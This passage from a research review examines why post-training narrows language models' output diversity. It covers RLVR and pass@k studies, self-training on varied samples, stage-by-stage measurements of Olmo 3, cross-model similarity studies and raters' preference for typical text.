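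Sampling more varied answers helped far more than filtering them for correctness, much as an employer might gain more from widening its applicant pool than from testing the applicants. With four samples per problem, switching from ordinary sampling to GROOT or Verbalized Sampling added 10 to 12 points to pass@64. Among the more varied answers, training on correct ones instead of wrong ones added only about 3 points.

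The number of training problems solved can't account for the varied methods' advantage. With four samples each, GROOT solved 155 of 1,833 problems and ordinary sampling solved only 42. But ordinary sampling with 64 tries at temperature 1.5 solved 379, and the model trained on those answers still did much worse than the GROOT model.

The success of training on wrong answers is harder to interpret. The model fails almost all of these problems, so the sets of wrong answers were probably much larger than the sets of correct ones, which may have helped. Wrong programs can also contain a sound plan with a mistake in the details. Planning before solving might improve the reasoning itself, apart from any gain in variety. The result doesn't show that correctness is unimportant in general, especially on problems where the model already knows a good approach.

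The advantage also appeared in a task with no right answer. The model planned the next passage of a story, and Gurung and colleagues scored each plan by how much it helped predict the real passage. With 32 tries, the starting model produced a high-scoring plan for 1.97 percent of the passages. Training on ordinary top-scoring plans raised this to 2.08 percent, while training on plans from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 4.08 percent.

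Training the small model on its own varied answers worked better than training it on ordinary samples from a much larger model. When longer answers were allowed, its pass@64 on the unseen programming benchmarks was 13.4 percent after training on samples from a model with 235 billion parameters. With the same length limit, training on its own varied answers gave 20.1 percent with GROOT and 22.8 percent with Verbalized Sampling. All of these experiments used a single round of self-training, so they don't show whether the variety would survive repeated rounds. A developer could generate new approaches in every round, but a model that had narrowed might list fewer of them.

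### Several models instead of one

Another way to vary the training data is to draw it from several models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it evenly among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

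The single model predicted real text best at first, because it had seen all of the original data, but it then deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started worse and improved. Four models did best on average over the whole run, with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. When Hodel and West used a version of OPT with 350 million parameters, the single model deteriorated more severely, and the best number of models after ten rounds was 16 instead of 4.

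The benefit may arise because text from another model can contain information that the receiving model lacks, and because splitting the data means each model trains on less poor-quality text per round. Follow-up tests suggest the amount of data can't fully explain the result. The main experiments used beam search, which may have made the single model's decline steeper than random sampling would. At a temperature of 1, the single model did slightly better, but the benefit of using more models still grew with the number of rounds. Mixing in 10 percent real text helped the single model most and reduced the differences between the groups.

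Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real text, not how varied their outputs were. Wei and colleagues' mathematical results suggest that pooling could gradually make the models more alike. The experiment also used no reward. If a single reward filtered the pooled text, every model would train on the same preferences, so splitting the data would probably do little to protect against bias in that reward.

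## Experiments with reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, usually makes models more accurate on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether it widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

### One step of group-based training

GRPO, the most common algorithm, compares a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, weighting each by how far its score is from the group's average. The rarer result gets the larger weight. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so a sound first step loses probability if the final result is wrong (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies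 for LLM Reasoning*). A limit called clipping stops an answer from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20 percent.

If all eight answers have the same score, each score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the problem has no direct effect on the model. This is common for very hard and very easy problems. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time yields no right answer in 92 percent of groups of eight. A problem it solves 99 percent of the time yields no wrong answer just as often. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty.

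### Evidence that training narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They also tested programming and questions about images, and allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries.

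As training continued in one set of runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of tries.

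Trained models are less random than their base models, so the researchers tested whether this explained the loss by raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still trailed the base model, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 substantially, so it did not protect the rarer solutions.

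*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this account on a small scale. It examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always picked the most likely token, and right afterward. With 64 random samples per problem, the untrained model solved all 29. The problems were not very hard for it, since a single random sample was right 23.5 percent of the time. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but finds that longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

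### Evidence from prolonged training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could put the trained model ahead at every k. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that longer training with their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), could expand the range of problems a model can solve. *BroRL* (2025) cites ProRL as a demonstration that long training expands a model's reasoning boundaries, and proposes sampling more answers per problem as another way to extend training.

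*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the model, describes the training. The team started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a much larger model's solutions, rather than a base model. They trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They sampled at a temperature of 1.2 to keep the answers varied, discarded problems where the answers were all right or all wrong, and used a very weak KL penalty. Whenever progress stalled, they reset the penalty's reference point to a recent version of the model, which let the model keep moving away from its starting point.

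Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag, even on simple arithmetic, and the checker rejected them. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

First-try scores don't measure whether a trained model can solve problems that its starting model can't. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include several of the NVIDIA researchers, tested this on 3,404 questions. They gave two versions of the ProRL model and the starting model thousands of tries at most questions, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. For each version, they counted the questions that only it or only the starting model ever got right. They did the same for four larger models from other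 RLVR projects.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Luck affects these counts. A model with a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail 8,192 times in a row about 37 percent of the time. But if training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalance for ProRL is far too large to be luck. For the Phi-4 model, 16 gains against 23 losses could easily be chance.

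The results vary by task and give both sides some support. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL was right 96 percent of the time on one try and the starting model 12 percent, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on one try and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 tries ProRL scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. On three other puzzle types, including a larger graph-coloring task, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of tries tested. Of the 48 questions that its second version newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics. Prolonged training therefore let the model solve some questions that had been out of its practical reach, but on these benchmarks it lost more than three times as many.

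### Overtraining on solved problems

Liu (2026) notes in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if each problem had its own model and training followed the exact gradient, the chance of solving it would never fall. When rewarding right answers makes some problems harder to solve, the cause must therefore be limited sampling, the sharing of one network among all problems, or both. Three explanations from 2026 emphasize different aspects of these causes.

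In June, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributed the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets a problem right one time in eight, its pass@256 is almost 1. More training can barely raise it, but can keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. A single success in eight tries may be luck, but even a problem with a true success rate of 1 percent has a pass@256 of 92 percent.

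The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. This is good evidence that the later training did more harm than good. The researchers also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so a falling pass@256 can hide real gains.

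One experiment tested this explanation directly by restricting training to problems with a set number of right answers out of eight. Training only on problems with no right answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested. Training on problems with more right answers tended to lower pass@256, and by more as the number of right answers rose.

However, this experiment changed both the problems and the mix of right and wrong answers the model trained on. The overtraining study scored right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the model still learned from groups whose answers all scored the same. A problem with no right answers supplied only wrong answers to train on, and a problem with eight right answers supplied only right ones. Zhu and colleagues had already found that training on wrong answers alone improves pass@k at every k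 they tested, so the result may reflect which answers the model trained on as much as which problems.

The researchers turned the idea into a method that weights each problem by how much it could still raise pass@k. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the method raised pass@1 from 28.5 to 37.1 percent and left pass@256 at 78.5 percent, while a standard algorithm lowered pass@256 to 68.7 percent. The method also gives right answers less weight than wrong ones, so this experiment doesn't separate the two causes either.

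### Losing rare solutions before they are sampled

Zhou, writing in July, studies problems the model rarely solves. Most groups for such a problem contain no right answer, so they have no direct effect on the model. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the shared network and may make the rare solution even rarer before GRPO can reinforce it. The model ends up consistently giving a wrong answer that was never rewarded.

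Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Averaged over three runs, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, and the trained model was still ahead at 64 tries. Pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Zhou then added a safeguard that draws eight answers to each problem from the original model. If none is right, the safeguard replaces the usual update on that problem with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0 percent and pass@256 to 73.0 percent. In a single run, leaving those problems out gave 26.7 and 70.5 percent, so the penalty seems to help more than skipping the problems.

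The more detailed evidence is less reliable. In a follow-up with 3,000 problems, Zhou reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems, compared with 91 under the safeguard. But an appendix puts the total lost among all problems at 201. The figures of 654 and 201 can't both be right if they describe the same set of problems.

The two accounts lead to nearly opposite advice about a problem that the model gets wrong in all eight attempts. The overtraining study trains hardest on it, using the wrong answers, while Zhou protects it from training. Both methods raised pass@1 and kept or improved pass@256, so neither result shows that the explanation behind the method is correct. In both accounts, training too long does harm. In one of Zhou's runs, stopping after 300 of 1,000 steps gave the same pass@1 as finishing but a higher pass@256, at 70.2 percent instead of 68.4.

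### The theorem that gains have a price

In October, Liu argued that under certain conditions some loss is unavoidable. Liu's mathematical model has a fixed list of strategies that all problems share. The language model picks strategy j with probability wⱼ, and that strategy solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ. The chance of solving the problem on one try is

pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼqₓⱼ

Training changes only the probabilities w. It multiplies each wⱼ by e^(τfⱼ), where fⱼ is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ measures the amount of training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability toward strategies with high average success and away from the rest.

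For example, suppose algebra always solves 80 percent of the problems, drawings always solve the other 20 percent, and neither method solves the rest. A model that uses algebra 70 percent of the time and drawings 30 percent has a pass@1 of 62 percent and a pass@8 of 99 percent. If training raises its use of algebra to 95 percent, pass@1 rises to 77 percent, but pass@8 falls to 87 percent.

The theorem needs two assumptions, which do different work:

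- Exclusive specialization means that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. Any change in the mix then takes probability from at least one strategy, so every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve.
- Fine coverage means that only strategies with below-average success can solve the problems that were hardest for the original model. Together with the first assumption, it guarantees that the original model wins at a large enough k.

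Even when each strategy is the best at something, training can favor some over others without lowering success on any problem. Liu gives an example with two specialist strategies and a generalist that is nearly as good as they are on their own problems and much better on a third. Shifting probability from the specialists to the generalist raises average success and makes no problem harder. Even if training does lower success on some problems, the trained model's overall pass@k may stay above the original model's at every k if a strategy that training favors can also solve the hardest problems.

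According to the paper's subtitle, every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, which is broader than what the theorem proves. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, so the model can't learn a new method or get better at an old one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out either one in real training.

Liu describes the findings of Yue and colleagues and of ProRL as two cases of one conditional statement, but does not test whether ProRL meets the conditions. It probably violates the first in at least one respect, because an answer in the right tags succeeds wherever the same answer in the wrong tags would, so a model can drop the wrong tags without making any problem harder. The many questions ProRL lost are consistent with specialization elsewhere. On the three puzzle types where it stayed ahead, fine coverage may not have held, or the model may have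 learned something new, which the theorem excludes. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how well each strategy works on each problem before and after training.

As a check on real data, Liu uses Zhou's results for ordinary GRPO. The original model overtakes the trained one once, between 64 and 256 tries. With Zhou's safeguard, the trained model leads at every number of tries measured. Liu suggests that the original model may still overtake it with more tries, which no finite experiment could rule out.

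### Replaying the original model's answers

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a model with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones. When the two groups began with equal probability and equal rewards, one still became more likely than the other by chance, generally faster when each update used fewer samples. Of 900 further runs, some of which began with unequal groups, 832 reached a point where one group was expected to appear less than once per update. Only 2.6 percent of those recovered within the next 200 updates. A fair filter that keeps only a few answers causes the same kind of chance loss.

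As a remedy, they sample 128 answers to each problem from the original model before training, discard the wrong ones and keep a few that differ as much as possible in meaning. They then train on a saved answer only when the current model has become less likely to write it. The saved answers act as reference data, which Ferbach and colleagues' theorem also predicts will limit the loss of diversity.

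On a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, the average results on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with constant training on saved answers | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| GRPO with replay only when needed | 24.9% | 46.9% |

Training on the saved answers constantly, rather than selectively, lost most of the gain in pass@1. But selective replay's advantage over ordinary GRPO at eight tries is small, and most of it comes from solving three more problems on AMC 2023, a test with only 40. The simulation shows convincingly that chance alone can eliminate a good solution, but the benchmark results are much weaker evidence that this is the main cause of losses in real training.

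### Changing the update rule

Ba and colleagues kept the reward but changed how the model learns from it. They used evolution strategies, a method that creates several versions of the model (32 in this case), each with small random changes to all the weights. It scores each version's answers and moves the original model toward the changes that scored well, without targeting the probabilities of particular tokens.

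One study compared GRPO with evolution strategies, giving both methods the same amount of computation. It trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and a fourth on harder problems. In the grade-school setting, GRPO finished below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting models in both settings. So training on a right-or-wrong reward doesn't have to reduce pass@k, and the declines seem to come partly from how GRPO learns from that reward.

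GRPO improved first-try accuracy (pass@1) more, though, and the comparison didn't adjust for that. Some of the advantage of evolution strategies may therefore come from changing the model's behavior less. Stopping GRPO once it reached the same pass@1 as evolution strategies would be a fairer test.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, with supervised fine-tuning, using the same starting model and dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with one try (40.8 percent to 36.0) but lower with 256 tries (55.2 percent to 66.9). Fine-tuning matched or improved on the starting model's coverage on all six benchmarks. This is compatible with the finding that rejection sampling narrows a model faster than GRPO, because supervised fine-tuning can also use solutions the model did not write itself.

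### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k ignores variety among correct answers. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, it would stay the same if one of the two correct groups disappeared and the other took over its probability. The usual measure of randomness may miss such losses too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that average uncertainty about the next token rose in some trained models while their final answers became more concentrated. The number of questions a model solves can also stay the same while the questions themselves change. On one reasoning test, a model solved 12 questions both before and after training, but only 10 of them were the same.

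Lucky guesses become a serious problem at large k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right answer 23 percent of the time in 256 tries and 99.97 percent of the time in 8,192. Models don't guess evenly over that range, but a model with more varied wrong answers will guess correctly by luck more often. On AIME 2024, Wu, Xuan and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 93.3 percent for the starting model and 83.3 percent for ProRL. Luck could account for that difference of three problems.

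Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, with one unclear case left out, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of these successes were genuine, but the samples are small. Programming provides stronger evidence, because it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing and the base models still overtook the trained ones.

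A high pass@k is useful in practice only to someone who can generate k samples and recognize the right answer among them. Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure practical usefulness. For a person who asks once and reads one answer, a model with a higher pass@1 is better even if its pass@256 has fallen. Rare solutions matter more when a program can check many attempts, as in software with good tests. They also matter more when developers want to keep training the model, because GRPO can't reinforce right answers to a problem if the model no longer produces any.

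## Measurements of released models

Developers put a model through several kinds of training before releasing it, and researchers disagree about which kind reduces variety the most. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among a model's answers to one prompt and between its answers to different prompts. Other researchers later attributed sameness in stories to DPO and sameness in reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that these studies didn't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of the data.

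### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and measured the average embedding distance between them.

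The copies belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were trained to do this on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They then also went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

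The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for supervised fine-tuning combines a loss and a recovery. The model had already lost 62 percent as a Think model, and training on the broader data restored 24 points, so losses at this stage are partly reversible.

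Su and colleagues advise against using average distance, but the Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16 to about 1.8. Both measures use the same embeddings, so the Vendi score isn't independent confirmation. Wording often became more varied. On a story-writing task, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

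The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but most of them had also changed much less, and a model that training has barely altered will naturally stay varied. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models were right on 50 to 61 percent of single tries, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for the final Instruct model and 93 percent for the final Think model.

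One RL-Zero model, which was trained longer on programming, is a better test. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 66.5 percent, up from the base model's 1.6 percent. Its programs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that pass/fail rewards for code narrow a model more than other rewards do. Their evidence is that the original programming model kept 88 percent of its variety, while the one trained to follow instructions kept 99 percent. But the version with longer programming training was more varied than the original on all eight tasks that the paper doesn't class as reasoning or programming, so the gap may be due more to the particular runs than to the type of reward.

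### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied even if it keeps every good answer. Karouzos and colleagues therefore took two measurements on six tasks with checkable answers: the average distance among all 16 answers, and the average distance among only the correct ones. Any fall in the second figure means the correct answers became less varied. The researchers attribute the rest of the overall fall to removed errors.

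In the earlier example with correct answers A (40 percent) and B (10 percent) and wrong answer C (50 percent), two random answers differ with probability 0.58, and two random correct answers differ with probability 0.32. If training removes only C, the probability for all answers falls to 0.32 and the probability for correct answers doesn't change, so none of the lost diversity comes from narrowing among correct answers. If training leaves only A, both probabilities fall to zero, and narrowing among correct answers accounts for 0.32 of the 0.58 lost, or 55 percent.

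The middle column of the table below shows the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report. The last column divides the average losses in their tables for the final Think and Instruct models.

| Task | Narrowing among correct answers, as reported | From the average losses |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
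| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The two calculations agree on the highest and lowest shares but not on MBPP. A comparison of program structure supports the higher MBPP figure. The average structural difference between correct programs is 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

The low figure for HumanEval is less reliable than it looks. With 16 tries per problem, the base model solved 14 percent of the problems, or about 23. Its correct programs therefore come from a few problems, probably easy ones, while the trained models' correct programs come from nearly all the problems. The paper's tables also give two very different accuracies for the base model on this test, 1.6 and 18 percent.

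The harm from narrowing depends largely on how much of the lost variety was among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, nearly all of it seems to have been wrong programs. If so, training removed errors, and someone who wants one working program has lost nothing. On IFEval, most of the loss was among answers that already followed the instructions, which hurts people who want several acceptable versions to choose from.

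Repeated sampling also becomes less useful when answers are alike. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved more problems than the final Instruct model with one try (87.7 versus 81.2 percent) but fewer with 16 tries (95.7 versus 98.2 percent). Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that were each right about 49 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 points for the model with more varied correct answers and 7 points for the other. They attribute the difference to the variety among correct answers, but voting also works better when wrong answers are scattered, so varied errors may explain some of it.

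No checker can separate good outputs from bad ones for stories or contested questions, where the losses of variety were among the largest. The final Think model lost 63 percent of the base model's variety on stories and 78 percent on PRISM, a set of prompts about values. Another language model, used as a judge, picked the trained model's stories over the base model's 97 percent of the time, so some of the lost variety was presumably bad writing, but the rest may have been good stories or legitimate points of view.

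### How much of the loss came from selection?

The largest loss in Olmo 3 came from the first step, imitating two teachers, in which no reward ranked the model's own answers. This step is more like sending every new employee to the same two instructors than hiring by test score, to which training a model on its own top-rated outputs might be compared. DPO and reinforcement learning, which do select, account for 27 or 28 of the 66 points that the Instruct line lost. In the Think line, their effects cancel out.

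DeepSeek-R1, one of the teachers, was also trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so some of the narrowness that Olmo 3 picked up may have begun as selection in another company's model. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure how varied the teachers' answers were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Selection on a reward could still remove a lot of variety on a particular task. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct line's variety from 61 to 82 percent of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 45 percent. Most of that drop reversed the gain from DPO. Single-try accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 percent.

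The stages always run in the same order, which makes their effects hard to compare. DPO may have removed little variety from the Think line only because little was left. On one programming task in the Instruct line, where supervised fine-tuning had removed 9 percent of the base model's variety, DPO removed 63 percent. The study also covers only one model family at one size. The researchers deleted the Think models' written reasoning before measuring variety, so two solutions that reached the same short answer by different methods would count as nearly identical.

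### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared finished models without tracing the stages of training. They asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real users, collected 50 answers per question from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings match. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

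Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these figures need a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, only about 0.11, but answers to the same question share a topic, a language and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. It was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after a fairer comparison. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

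Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. The original study had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but 90.2 percent of the answers in its data mentioned a river and only 3.3 percent mentioned weaving. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without human answers for comparison, nobody can say whether models overuse it.

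Several studies have made comparisons with people:

- Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 models on prompts that invite different answers and found them significantly less varied than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. The prompts include requests for random choices, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025).
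- Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after they controlled for the structure of the answers, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports.
- *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) puts average similarity at 0.857 within a model, 0.750 between models and 0.657 between people answering the same prompts. Basque was the one language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'.

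In the multilingual study, the similarity figure of 0.857 for one model comes from asking it the same question repeatedly, while the human figure of 0.657 comes from about three different people per prompt. A person who answered the same question many times would repeat things too. A fairer comparison with a workforce is between different models, at 0.750, and different people, at 0.657, which is a smaller gap. But when thousands of people ask one popular model the same question, the answers they get will be about as similar as those behind the 0.857 figure.

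Switching models adds some variety. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares 18 models, including GPT-5.4-Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 25 measures of text. The average embedding distance is 0.101 between answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models, which is 74 percent larger. The study also computes a similarity score that is 1 if answers from different models are no further apart than answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. The score is 0.905, but it is high partly because the random pairs are 0.895 apart, about as far as answers to unrelated questions in Schaeffer and colleagues' data. If the two studies' embeddings are comparable, even answers expressing different ideas would score about 0.76.

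### Did the base models already have favorites?

If models from different companies favor the same answers, one company's reward is unlikely to be the whole cause. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models learn these preferences in pretraining and that later training brings them out. They tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, on the questions from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning increased the similarity only slightly. The 0.7 figure is weak evidence because answers with different ideas can also score as similar.

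Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics they would test or the images they expected. The model still showed a preferred image for four of five topics. When they added one example with the most common image for each topic, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of new metaphors. One example comparing the topic to food had no such effect. For time, the food image became common only after they added five to seven copies of the example.

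Base models also favored particular metaphors without any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked for a plain completion, Llama compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they began the text with a cheerful offer of help, as a chatbot might, 87 percent of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85 percent of Olmo 3's metaphors and 76 percent of Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

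A base model's variety therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and some of the 62 percent that Olmo 3 lost may reflect a switch to writing like an assistant. That switch can't explain the whole loss, because the Instruct line recovered much of its variety when it trained on broader data, and an assistant's favorites don't always match those of its base model. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

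Clichés can also come from post-training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Human raters prefer typical text

Raters may add to the sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured each answer's probability under two base models. Raters tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimated strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one model and 0.65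 ± 0.07 with the other.

To work out what this does in training, they write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

Under RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β, the best model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model)^γ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and the base model gives A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. With an unbiased reward, γ is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If raters' preference for typical answers raises γ to 2, the odds become 16 to 1 and A's share rises to 94 percent. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect.

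The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the test on HelpSteer used the average per token. Taken at face value, a coefficient of 0.57 on the per-token average equals 0.0057 on the log-probability of a 100-token answer. If β is 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, a negligible change. If β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, γ would be about 6.7. The test also matched answers only on correctness. Predictable text may be clearer or better organized, in which case raters had good reason to find it more helpful.

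If raters are biased toward conventional answers, the reward both narrows the model and overstates the quality of those answers. An interviewer who favors conventional candidates would distort hiring in the same two ways. Raters at different companies probably share this bias, which could help explain why the companies' models resemble one another. It can't directly explain the loss of diversity from supervised fine-tuning, where no one compares answers, although the teacher models may have learned the bias from their own raters.

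### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't by themselves fix the loss of variety. They base this on making the Think models answer without written reasoning, which lowered accuracy and left variety about the same on most tasks. Summaries did become more varied, but they were much worse. On one set of online posts, the average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, while the judge preferred the summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38 percent.

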